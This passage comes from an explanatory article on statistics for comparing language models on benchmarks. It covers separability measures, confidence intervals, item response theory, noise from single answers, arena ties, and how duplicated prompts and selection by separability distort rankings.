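An evaluator can prevent this by drawing each prompt together with its copies, as clustered standard errors keep related prompts together. The intervals then return to their original width. Without this step, a designer could raise a benchmark's separability by filling templates with new numbers.

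This effect may have slightly inflated the original figure for Arena-Hard-Auto, even though its designers removed duplicate prompts. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, with their positions swapped, which gives 1,000 judgments per model from 500 prompts. The headline figure of 87.4% used both judgments, while the 80.5% in the comparison with random prompts used only one per prompt. Some of the gain is real, because swapping the answers cancels the judge's preference for whichever comes first or second. But Li and colleagues describe resampling the judgments. If they drew the two judgments on a prompt separately, the bootstrap treated them as independent evidence, and part of the gain has the same cause as in the example of X and Y.

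### Overlap is a strict test of a difference

Models with overlapping intervals can still differ clearly. If two independent scores each have a standard error of s, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds

2 × 1.96 × s = 3.92s.

The standard error of the gap is √2 × s, so a direct test at the usual 5% level needs a gap of only 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the same point about medical image classifiers, where checking for overlap is conservative and can miss small but significant differences. On the 1,800 different prompts, the gap between X and Y is 2.1 times its standard error, so a direct test would have separated them before anyone copied a prompt.

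The two rules can give quite different counts on real results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of programming requests. The 95% intervals in its main results separate 14 of the 45 pairs of agents. A direct test calculated from the same intervals, treating the agents' scores as independent, would separate about 22.

The threshold is usually even lower in the paired test Miller recommends, which uses the difference between two models' results on each prompt. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, publishes confidence intervals only for head-to-head comparisons, because intervals for separate scores leave out the correlation between models.

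Paired tests do not always find more differences than checking whether intervals overlap, because an evaluator who runs hundreds of tests must set a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. *AusClinBench* (2026) uses about 136 questions on Australian clinical policy to compare 28 models. The overlap check separates 155 of the 378 pairs of models, and paired tests corrected for the number of comparisons separate 154.

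None of those separated pairs is among the five highest-scoring models that the benchmark ran through company APIs. These five models range from GPT-6 Astra Pro at 92.7% to Claude Fable 5 at 82.2%, and neither method supports any order among them. The benchmark's overall separability of 41% therefore doesn't help someone choose between its leaders. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports two numbers that are more useful for that choice: the share of adjacent pairs in the ranking whose intervals do not overlap, and the number of models that are statistically indistinguishable from the leader.

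### How many leaders share first place

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, counted how many leading entries on *SWE-bench Verified* could not be told apart. They used the public leaderboard of February 27, 2026, which had 173 entries, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The researchers drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's 500, ranked all the entries on that draw, and did this 5,000 times. For each entry, they recorded the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of the draws. Going down the leaderboard, they kept adding entries to a tier as long as all the ranges in it shared at least one rank.

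The leading tier contained 13 entries. The two systems tied for first came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third system, two tasks behind them, came first in 26.4%. The range of ranks was 1 to 6 for both leaders and 1 to 7 for the third system.

The leading tier's size of 13 depends on the settings. With ranges that cover 90%, 95% or 99% of the draws, the tier grows to 15, 24 or 29 entries. Drawing 268 tasks instead of 500 also makes the scores about 37% noisier. Xu and colleagues chose smaller draws because an ordinary bootstrap treats chance gaps between equally good models as real, but smaller draws can also hide real gaps. In another test, they shifted the results of all tasks from the same software project together, and only four entries remained in the leading tier. Part of that drop may be because the test did not use smaller draws, and the result is rough because there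 were only 12 projects.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones in this snapshot, so we can infer little about today's leaders from the count. In the snapshot, 12 of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined had more than one entry in the top tier. The instruction-following part of *LiveBench*, with only 50 tasks, had the most crowded top tier, with 19 of 81 models.

When many entries are this close, the top one has usually also been lucky. Xu and colleagues estimate that the two leaders' scores on *SWE-bench Verified* were 0.9 points too high for this reason. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Halving the expected error takes about four times as many tasks.

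### The spread of results on one prompt

Prompt separability shows where the differences between models come from. Liu and colleagues define it as

separability = (1 / M²) × sum over all models i and j of |result of i − result of j|,

where M is the number of models. The sum includes each pair in both orders, as well as a difference of zero between each model and itself.

With only two models, X and Y, M² is 4. On an arithmetic prompt their success rates are 90% and 60%, so the four differences are 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the separability is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. On a coding or writing prompt the rates are 50% and 70%, which gives 0.4 / 4 = 0.10, so arithmetic prompts separate these two models best.

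The values are half the actual gaps of 0.30 and 0.20 because the formula includes each model's comparison with itself. Averaging only over pairs of different models would make the values M / (M − 1) times as large. That factor is 2 for two models but only 1.06 for the 17 models in Liu and colleagues' main experiment. It is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't change which prompts separate models best.

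For a prompt that each model either solves or fails, the formula simplifies to 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of models that solve it. If three of ten models solve it, the separability is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Separability is highest, at 0.5, when half the models solve the prompt, and it is 0 when all or none do.

For such prompts, separability depends only on how many models succeed. A prompt that the five best of ten models solve has the same value as one that only the five worst solve, because the absolute value removes the sign of every difference. The measure also weights every pair of models equally. Among 17 models, a prompt that only the best one solves has a separability of 0.11, compared with 0.50 for a prompt that eight of them solve. But the first prompt may be the only one that distinguishes first place from second.

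Liu and colleagues introduced the formula for a simulation in which each prompt needs a mix of skills, so opposite strengths can cancel. If a prompt depends equally on arithmetic and coding, X's expected result is 70% and Y's is 65%, and the separability is 0.025. That is much lower than for a pure arithmetic or coding prompt, even though the mixed prompt involves both of the skills on which X and Y differ.

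The paper describes the formula as consistent with how Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts were selected. The connection is indirect, since Li and colleagues chose prompts by a language model's ratings of their quality and measured separability for the finished benchmark. The two measures can also respond differently to copied prompts. Prompt separability is calculated for one prompt at a time, so a copy has exactly the same value as the original. The calculation cannot detect the repetition, but copying does not raise any prompt's value either.

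### Telling two models' answers apart

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a person's vote may depend on which answers happened to appear. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, designed generation separability to predict when this will happen. They sample five answers from each of two models and measure how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. By default they use a version of BERTScore that also penalises differences in length, and for translations they use BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases.

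A model's self-alignment is the average similarity among its own answers. The cross-alignment of two models is the average similarity over all 25 pairs that combine an answer from one with an answer from the other. Then

separability = larger self-alignment − cross-alignment.

Ghosh and colleagues describe four typical scenarios, which cover 97.5% of the roughly 30,000 cases in their experiments. The numbers here are only illustrations.

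| Scenario | Self-alignment of A | Self-alignment of B | Cross-alignment | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is consistent, and they differ from each other | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both models' answers vary widely | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A is consistent, and B's answers vary widely | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All the answers are alike | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The formula uses the larger self-alignment because one consistent model is enough to tell the two sets of answers apart. In one real case with high separability, one model summarised a news story about Ciudad Juárez in the same two sentences each time, while the other's summaries varied and included the name of the city's tourism campaign. In a case with low separability, both models simplified a sentence about a drug in almost identical words.

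To test the measure, the researchers recruited 30 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each text, a rater read the news article or dialogue, then compared five pairs of summaries from the same two models. The study covered four combinations of models and datasets, with 50 texts in each and three raters per text, for a total of 600 sets of five comparisons. The researchers counted a set as inconsistent if the rater preferred one model in some pairs and the other model in others.

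Most sets were inconsistent when separability was 0.2 or lower. At about 0.4, fewer than half were inconsistent in each of the four combinations. On 100 news articles, raters picked the same model only 46% of the time. Consistency is a demanding standard, though, because one dissenting vote makes the whole set inconsistent. A rater who preferred one model's summaries 85% of the time would choose it in all five pairs only about 44% of the time.

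Three language-model judges showed broadly the same pattern, with two exceptions. They always preferred GPT-3.5 to FLAN-T5-XXL, an older Google model, while people sometimes chose FLAN-T5-XXL. Two of the judges were GPT models, so this could be a bias towards their own family. The judges were also inconsistent in choosing between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, even at higher separability. The human study covered only English summaries, so it is weaker evidence for other tasks.

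Ghosh and colleagues also used the measure to decide how far each vote should move an Elo rating. They multiply the usual constant K by

2 / (1 + e^(−6 × (separability − 0.4))).

The factor is 1 at a separability of 0.4, about 0.46 at 0.2 and about 1.72 at 0.7. A win over an equal opponent normally adds 2 points when K is 4, but it would add 0.9 points on a prompt with a separability of 0.2 and 3.4 points on one with a separability of 0.7.

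In a pilot with the 600 sets of ratings, this weighting narrowed the gaps between models. Ghosh and colleagues take this to mean that the models are more alike than ordinary Elo ratings suggest. Some of the narrowing could be mechanical, because smaller updates keep ratings closer to their starting values after a limited number of votes. The threshold and the other constants are also a matter of choice. A prompt with low separability can still be useful. If two models write nearly the same summary of every article, a user who needs summaries learns that either will do. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues recommend giving such prompts less weight instead of removing them all.

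### One prompt under all three measures

Suppose two models, P and Q, explain why the sky is blue. P always writes a bulleted list and Q always writes a paragraph, but both explanations are correct and equally clear. Each model's self-alignment is 0.9 and their cross-alignment is 0.4, so generation separability is 0.5. The other two measures depend on how the evaluator scores the answers.

| Measure | Marks for correctness | A judge who always prefers lists |
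|---|---|---|
| Generation separability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt separability | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect of many such prompts on separability with confidence | They do not separate P and Q | They separate P and Q |

If both answers get full marks, the prompt separability is 0, and more prompts like it would never separate the models. If the judge always prefers lists, P wins every comparison. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1 gives a prompt separability of (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Enough such prompts will separate P and Q with confidence, purely because of how their answers are formatted.

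If half of human raters always preferred lists and half always preferred paragraphs, the average preference would be zero, but each rater would be perfectly consistent. Generation separability predicts only how consistent each rater is. Ghosh and colleagues did not expect different raters to agree.

Li and colleagues found that style can have a large effect on a real benchmark. When they told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in as much detail as possible, its score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 44.5 to 53.5. Intervals on this benchmark usually extend less than 3 points either way, so the same model with and without that instruction would count as a separated pair. After they adjusted the scores for the length and formatting of the answers, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7. For the original 20 models, the adjustment barely changed separability, which went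 from 87.4% to 86.8%, but agreement with human votes adjusted in the same way rose from 94.4% to 98.6%.

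## Discrimination, noise and prompts that separate models wrongly

Prompt separability, the average absolute difference between models' results on one prompt, ignores which models did better. A prompt with a wrong answer key can therefore have high separability. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B, but the key lists C, a common wrong answer. The three strongest of five models choose B and are marked wrong, while the two weakest choose C and are marked right. The separability is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5, although the weaker model scored higher in every pair whose results differ.

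### Comparing a prompt with the rest of the test

Discrimination is positive if success on a prompt rises with ability and negative if success falls as ability rises. The simplest estimate is the item-rest correlation, which is the correlation across all models between the result on one prompt and the total score on all the others. Suppose the five models solve 9, 8, 6, 4 and 3 of the ten other prompts.

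| Prompt | Results, strongest model first | Separability | Item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Wrong key | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.48 | −0.90 |
| Results unrelated to ability | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.48 | 0 |

Unlike separability, the correlation can distinguish between these prompts. Calculating it requires every model's result on every prompt, which developers rarely publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should release these results by default. The paper's team has built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 prompts.

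### Slope, difficulty and information

A correlation gives one number for the whole group of models, but a prompt can be useful for some models and useless for others. The two-parameter item response model describes this with a curve for each prompt:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

This is Yen's curve without the allowance for guessing or the constant 1.7. As before, θ is the ability of the model being tested. The difficulty b is now the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and the slope a measures discrimination.

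The information in a prompt is a²P(1 − P). It measures how much one result narrows the estimate of a model's ability, and it peaks at a²/4 when the ability equals the difficulty. For independent prompts the information adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Here is an easy prompt with a = 2 and b = −1:

| Ability of the model | Chance of success | Information | Standard error after 100 such prompts |
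|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 50% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0 (middling) | 88% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 2 (strong) | 99.8% | 0.01 | 1.0 |

Two weak models with abilities of −1.5 and −0.5 would solve this prompt 27% and 73% of the time. Two strong models, equally far apart at 1.5 and 2.5, would solve it 99.3% and 99.9% of the time. A harder prompt with b = 2 and a slope of 1 gives 25 times as much information about the strong model in the table as this easy prompt does, so the steepest prompts are not always the best.

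Because the formula squares the slope a, a prompt with a slope of −2 is as informative as one with a slope of 2, provided the evaluator knows about the reversal and treats failure as evidence of ability. Anyone who picks prompts by their information should therefore check the sign of the slope first.

Difficulty also loses its meaning when the slope is close to zero. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the exponent as cθ + β, where c is the slope, so the difficulty b is −β/c. If β is 0.5, a slope of 0.05 gives a difficulty of −10, and a slope of −0.05 gives +10. A tiny error in the slope can therefore change a prompt's estimated difficulty from extremely easy to extremely hard.

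Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the item response model to choose different prompts for each language model they tested. They first estimated the slope and difficulty of every prompt in six benchmarks, including *MMLU* and *HellaSwag*, from the results of 102 openly available language models. The test starts with one prompt and updates the estimate of the language model's ability after each answer. It then gives the remaining prompt with the most information at that ability, so a language model that keeps answering correctly gets harder prompts.

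The researchers tested this on six other models, using between 61 and 94 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each. They measured how much a model's rank differed between two benchmarks that test the same ability, and how much its scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Method | Rank distance, 50 prompts | Rank distance, 500 prompts | Variation, 50 prompts | Variation, 500 prompts |
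|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts, plain accuracy | 15.2 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 10.2 |
| Random prompts, estimated ability | 11.1 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Most informative prompts, estimated ability | 8.8 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank distance comes from replacing accuracy with estimated ability, which accounts for each prompt's difficulty and slope. Choosing informative prompts mainly makes the scores steadier, and with 500 prompts it hardly changes the rank distance.

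The method also avoids bad prompts. Random sets of 100 *MMLU* questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for the sets the method selected. Hofmann and colleagues require every slope to be above zero, so their model can't identify a prompt as reversed. It probably gives such prompts slopes near zero, so the method doesn't select them. A more serious limit is that the method can't distinguish among new models good enough to need the prompts that none of the 102 models solved, because it gives all those prompts the same maximum difficulty until someone refits it with newer results.

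### What negative discrimination signals

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, allowed negative slopes in order to find bad questions. They fitted item response models to the results of 161 systems on 11,873 questions from *SQuAD 2.0*, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They inspected 60 questions by hand, ten from each of six groups, including those with the most negative slopes, slopes near zero and the highest slopes. Errors were much more common among the questions with negative slopes. In one case, the answer key listed a question as unanswerable although the passage contained the answer. Ten questions per group is a small sample, and the three authors who judged them often disagreed about which were flawed.

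In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger check, using results from 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks. They flagged the 50 most suspicious prompts per benchmark using a kind of correlation designed for right-or-wrong results, and experts reviewed those prompts. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the experts confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50.

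Some of these flaws are in the grading. One *GSM8K* problem asks for the total cost of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so it penalised models for writing prices to two decimal places, as the problem does. In the safety benchmark *AIR-Bench*, a prompt in Australian slang asks for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. The prompt is meant to test whether models will write a negative stereotype, but models that misread the slang and wrote about an actual bird got better marks.

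A negative value is a reason to read the prompt, but often not a reason to delete it. Truong and colleagues found problems with about 30 of the first 100 *GSM8K* questions, and 93% of those were grading problems that a better grader would fix.

Some prompts with negative discrimination have nothing wrong with them. On the original twelve-prompt benchmark, X is better than Y at arithmetic, but for any arithmetic prompt, X solves an average of 6.7 of the other eleven prompts and Y solves 7.4. If these were the only models, every arithmetic prompt would have negative discrimination, because most of the test measures something else. This can happen when models have specialised strengths. Truong and colleagues show that it shouldn't happen if models that are good at one skill tend to be good at the others and no skill makes a prompt harder to solve.

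Low discrimination also needs careful interpretation. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the *MMLU* subjects with the lowest average discrimination were college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics, while high school government and politics had the highest. The low values may be explained by the relative difficulty of the mathematics questions for the models in the study, and by the use of an ability score fitted to the whole exam, which mostly reflects the other subjects. The questions could still be good tests of mathematics.

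### How many models an estimate needs

With few models, discrimination can also be negative by chance. Suppose a sound prompt has a true item-rest correlation of 0.3. With 17 independent models, the estimate would be negative about one time in eight. On a benchmark of 1,000 such prompts, a reviewer would have to read about 120 false alarms, compared with about three if there were 80 models.

Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large ones. In their tests on *GSM8K*, the share of flagged prompts that were really flawed rose with both the number of models and the number of organisations. Variety matters because models with similar training data make similar mistakes, so ten versions of Llama provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. Many benchmark papers test far fewer models, so their estimates for single prompts are unreliable,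 even if their averages are sound.

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, look for reversed prompts with a method that doesn't rely on the rest of the test. They assume that a larger model should beat a smaller one from the same family, and count inversions, in which the larger model fails a prompt and the smaller one solves it. With 11 models from four families, they compared 15 benchmarks and converted each inversion rate into a score:

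alignment = e^(−12 × inversion rate).

*SIQA*, a test of social reasoning, scored 0.23, which corresponds to inversions in about 12% of comparisons. The mathematics competition *AIME 2024* scored 0.85, which corresponds to inversions in about 1.4%. Qian and colleagues report that benchmarks with widely spread scores rarely have few inversions, though *AIME 2024* was an exception.

These inversion rates reflect both bad prompts and luck. If a larger and a smaller model each have a 50% chance of solving a sound prompt, an inversion will occur 25% of the time. On a very hard benchmark, the smaller model seldom solves anything, so few inversions can occur. The good score of *AIME 2024* may be partly due to its difficulty.

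### One answer per model is mostly noise

Luck affects prompt separability even more. Evaluators usually collect one answer from each model and mark it right or wrong. If two models have success rates of p and q, their results differ when one succeeds and the other fails, so the expected absolute difference is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

| Success rates | True gap | Expected difference with one answer each |
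|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% (identical models) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 60% (X and Y on arithmetic) | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 50% and 70% (X and Y on coding or writing) | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Two identical models appear to differ more than X and Y do on arithmetic. If either model succeeds 50% of the time, the expected difference between single answers is 0.50 whatever the other's success rate, so it does not reflect the gap between them. For two models, prompt separability is half the difference. Using the true success rates, arithmetic prompts separate X and Y best, at 0.15 compared with 0.10 for the other prompts. With one answer from each model, arithmetic prompts average 0.21, below the other prompts' 0.25.

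Random results can give a prompt high separability even when many models are tested. If 17 models each have a 50% chance of passing a prompt, its expected separability is 0.47, almost the highest possible. A designer who kept the prompts with the highest separability would therefore select prompts like this one. Discrimination is safer in this respect, because random results are unrelated to ability and so have an expected item-rest correlation of zero.

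The remedy is to sample several answers from each model and subtract the part of the difference that luck explains. Let x and y be the shares of successes in k answers from each model. On average, the squared difference is too large by the sampling variance of the two shares:

average of (x − y)² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)/k + q(1 − q)/k.

The true rates p and q are unknown, but an evaluator can estimate the two extra terms from the answers. The corrected value is

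(x − y)² − x(1 − x)/(k − 1) − y(1 − y)/(k − 1).

Dividing by k − 1 instead of k corrects for small samples understating the variance. With k = 1 the formula divides by zero, and a single answer isn't enough to tell luck from ability.

With ten answers each, the squared difference averages 0.05 for two identical models at 50% and 0.123 for X and Y on an arithmetic prompt. The correction brings these averages to 0 and 0.09, the squares of the true gaps of 0 and 0.30. Individual corrected values still vary a lot. If X solves 9 out of 10 and Y solves 6, the corrected value is 0.09 − 0.01 − 0.027 = 0.053. If two models both solve 5, it is −0.056. An evaluator should keep such negative values when averaging over prompts or pairs of models, since replacing them with zero would make the average too high again.

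Ten answers per model are few for judging one prompt, because the observed gap between X and Y on an arithmetic prompt would have a standard error of 18 points. Collecting 100 answers from each would reduce it to about 6. The evaluator also needs to sample with the randomness that users would encounter. At temperature 0, the repeated answers are nearly identical, so the estimated variance is close to zero and the correction has almost no effect.

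### Ties come from easy prompts

The tie rate in an arena depends heavily on how easy the prompt is, so a tie often doesn't mean that two models are equally good. Suppose a visitor declares a tie whenever both models succeed or both fail. By the same calculation, X and Y would tie on 58% of arithmetic prompts. Two identical models would tie on only 50% of prompts if their success rates were 50%, but on about 90% if their success rates were 95%.

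Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this idea on three sets of arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They compared the usual procedure, which updates the ratings after every vote, with one that skips the update after a tie.

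Skipping those updates improved four rating systems' predictions, including predictions of ties, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms. Elo improved the most. On the image votes, its accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the gain did not come from using less data.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale of 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0 and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective prompts. The difference between the two models' ratings had little effect, with ties only 4% to 11% less likely even among the pairs with the largest differences.

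This is good evidence that a tie gives more information about the prompt than about the models, but weaker evidence for leaving ties out of a rating. If models X and Y tie on 58% of arithmetic prompts, with X winning 36% and Y winning 6%, counting each tie as half a win puts X about 108 points ahead on the Elo scale used in chess, while ignoring ties puts it about 311 points ahead. The larger figure reflects how often X wins when there is a winner, not how much a user gains by choosing X.

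### Signal and noise in whole benchmarks

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) similarly compared real differences with random ones for whole benchmarks. Their signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Their noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints, also divided by the average. This noise therefore reflects changes between versions of a model, not between repeated answers from one version.

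The researchers wanted to know which benchmarks help developers choose training data. A developer can train small models on different datasets and pick the dataset whose model scores best, but this works only if large models trained on those datasets would rank in the same order. Using models trained on 25 datasets, the researchers checked how often each benchmark ranked a pair of small models in the same order as the corresponding pair of large ones. The ratio of signal to noise predicted this agreement with a correlation of 0.79, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. *HellaSwag* had little noise, but the models' scores were close together. *ARC Challenge*, a set of school science questions, had a wide spread of scores but a lot of noise.

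A finer score can raise the ratio without extra prompts. Heineman and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of marking its answers right or wrong. On *GSM8K* the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0, and the share of pairs in the same order rose from 46%, slightly worse than guessing, to 77%. This score requires access to the model's probabilities, and it rewards a model for giving a correct answer high probability even if the model would never produce that answer.

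The ratio might also help find bad questions, but the evidence is weak. Of the 20 *MMLU* subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. With 57 subjects, chance would put about seven there. The ratio also has no sign, so a benchmark with a reversed answer key could rank small and large models in the same wrong order and still look excellent.

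*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks using scores that developers published for 117 models between 2025 and April 2026. One of the index's three parts, called discrimination, combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's range with the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores. This is closer to separability, because it does not depend on which models lead. *SWE-Lancer*, a set of freelance programming jobs, got 0.998 out of 1 for discrimination, and *MMLU* got 0.32.

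The 2% threshold isn't based on sampling error. If the scores on a 300-question test span 15 points, a pair counts as different when its gap exceeds 0.3 points, which is less than one question. The number of models also affects the index. The programming test *HumanEval* scored 0.55, ahead of *MMLU-Pro* at 0.46, but only four models had reported a *HumanEval* score, compared with 47 for *MMLU-Pro*. All six pairs of those four models differed by more than the threshold. The index is useful for seeing which benchmarks still produce a spread of scores, but it can't show whether a particular difference is real.

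### How copies inflate discrimination

Discrimination corrects for the missing sign, but copied prompts can distort it because each copy helps define the ability that the other copies are scored against. Truong and colleagues give an identity in which a prompt's covariance with the total score equals its own variance plus its covariances with all the other prompts. The item-rest correlation leaves out the prompt's own variance to avoid comparing the prompt with itself. If the rest of the test contains an exact copy, that variance is added back, because the prompt's covariance with the copy equals its own variance.

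Take a prompt whose results are unrelated to those of the other eleven prompts on a test. Suppose all twelve have the same variance, v, and the other eleven have correlations of 0.1 with one another. The total of those eleven then has a variance of 22v. After someone adds m exact copies of the unrelated prompt, with the same results, its item-rest correlation is

m / √(m² + 22).

This is 0 without copies, 0.21 with one and 0.54 with three. The prompt still doesn't measure the ability that the other eleven measure, but it now looks like one of the best on the test. Near-duplicates have the same effect, but weaker.

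It takes many more copies to have this effect on a large benchmark. With 999 other prompts and the same correlations, three copies would raise the figure only to about 0.01, and a hundred would raise it to 0.30. So a stray duplicate is harmless, but a hundred variants of one template are a problem. The item response model has the same weakness, because it assumes that prompts are uncorrelated once ability is fixed, which is called having no local dependence. When a benchmark contains copies, the fitted ability shifts towards whatever they test, and the slopes fitted to the copies are too steep. Since information depends on the square of the slope, a slope that is 50% too high makes a prompt's peak information look more than twice as high as it is.

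Copying some prompts can even reverse the sign of other prompts' discrimination. Copying each of the four arithmetic prompts once puts X ahead of Y on the whole test. If we set aside any one coding prompt, X now solves 10.7 of the other fifteen on average and Y solves 9.7. Y is still better at coding, so with only these two models, the coding prompts' discrimination changes from positive to negative. A reviewer who relied on the sign would suspect the coding prompts and trust the repeated arithmetic ones.

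Leaving a prompt's copies out of its rest score corrects the figure for that prompt, but the rest score for the coding prompts still counts arithmetic twice. Merging related prompts before calculating anything corrects the figures for both. Designers of tests for people already do this. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) found three pairs of dependent questions in an astronomy test and merged each pair before estimating slopes. For AI benchmarks, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found residual correlations above 0.20 in only about 1% of prompt pairs on *HellaSwag* and 0.2% on *GSM8K*. Inflated slopes are therefore probably uncommon on these two benchmarks, and more likely on those whose designers generated many prompts from a few templates.

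## Why choosing the most separating prompts narrows a benchmark

A designer who wants a short benchmark with clear results might keep only the prompts with the highest separability. For models X and Y, those are the arithmetic prompts, which have a separability of 0.15, compared with 0.10 for coding and writing. If the designer keeps the top four of the original twelve prompts, X scores 90% and Y scores 60%, although Y leads on the full benchmark. Even removing just three coding or writing prompts puts X ahead, because it raises the weight of arithmetic to 4/9.

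The rule favours the model with the largest single advantage. X is 30 points better at arithmetic and Y is 20 points better at coding and at writing, so keeping only the prompts with the widest gap discards the evidence for Y's broader lead. Noisy results can reverse the selection. If the evaluator collects one answer from each model, luck makes the coding and writing prompts look more separating on average. The designer would then tend to drop arithmetic, and Y would lead by 20 points.

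### A simulated arena

A benchmark can also narrow gradually, as designers add prompts and developers build models to do well on them. Liu and colleagues simulated this with artificial models and prompts. Each model has a number for its ability at each of several unrelated skills. Each prompt has a share for each skill, and the shares add up to 1. The margin between two models on a prompt is

margin = sum over skills of (prompt's share × difference in ability).

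The simulation then runs in rounds:

1. Draw a starting set of prompts and models at random.
2. Draw 64 candidate prompts at random and add the one with the highest separability among the current models.
3. Add random improvements to candidate models until one of them takes first place in the Elo ranking, and add that model.
4. Go back to step 2.

A second version of the simulation skips step 2, so the prompts never change. Liu and colleagues ran 32 trials and tracked skill entropy, which measures how evenly the average prompt or model spreads over the skills. With three skills, entropy is 1.10 if each has a third of the total, 0.64 if the split is 80%, 10% and 10%, and 0 if only one skill is left.

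The models' entropy fell even when the prompts stayed fixed. A random starting set always has slightly more prompts for some skills than others, and developers who want the top rating gain most by improving their models at the most common skill. If arithmetic makes up 40% of the prompts and two other skills make up 30% each, one unit of improvement in arithmetic adds 0.4 to a model's average margin, while one unit in either of the other skills adds 0.3. Adding the most separating prompts lowered the models' entropy further and also lowered the prompts' entropy. In the trial the paper details, the models and the prompts ended up concentrated on the same skill.

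A prompt's separability can't exceed the average spread of its skills, weighted by their shares, so the most separating prompt possible tests only the skill on which the models already differ most. Suppose ten models are equally good at everything, and an eleventh is one unit better at arithmetic. Only arithmetic has any spread, so the designer picks the candidate with the largest share of arithmetic. With three skills, the best of 64 random candidates is typically about 90% arithmetic, while the average candidate is one third arithmetic. Adding this prompt makes arithmetic a larger part of the benchmark. The next developer then has more reason to improve their model's arithmetic, which widens the spread again.

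Skill entropy held up when the simulation instead used the game-based ratings that a later section describes.

Liu and colleagues used a simulation because nobody can rerun the development of real models under different rating systems, or separate the pursuit of ratings from developers' other motives. The simulation shows that the feedback loop can occur, but its assumptions probably make the loop stronger than it is in practice. It assumes that skills are unrelated, whereas real models that are good at one skill tend to be good at others. It also assumes that ability has no upper limit. On real right-or-wrong prompts, separability falls to zero once every model succeeds, so a designer who selects by it would eventually have to switch to another skill or write harder prompts for the same one. The visitors who supply an arena's prompts don't choose them by separability, so the loop is a more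 realistic concern for a benchmark whose designers regularly replace prompts that no longer separate the leaders.

### Two older warnings

Test designers met a similar problem long before language models. They distinguish a test's reliability, how consistently it measures something, from its validity, how well it measures what it is supposed to. Random error weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between a test score and the ability behind it, so a more reliable test should also be more valid. The psychologist Jane Loevinger pointed out in *The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory* (1954) that this holds only up to a point, after which making the items agree more closely lowers validity.

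Suppose a test has twelve right-or-wrong items, half of the test-takers pass each one, and ability follows a bell curve. If every pair of items has a correlation of 1/3, the test's reliability is 0.86 and the total score correlates with ability at 0.90. If the items agree perfectly, reliability rises to 1, but everyone scores either 0 or 12. The test can then only divide people into an upper and a lower half, and the score's correlation with ability falls to 0.80.

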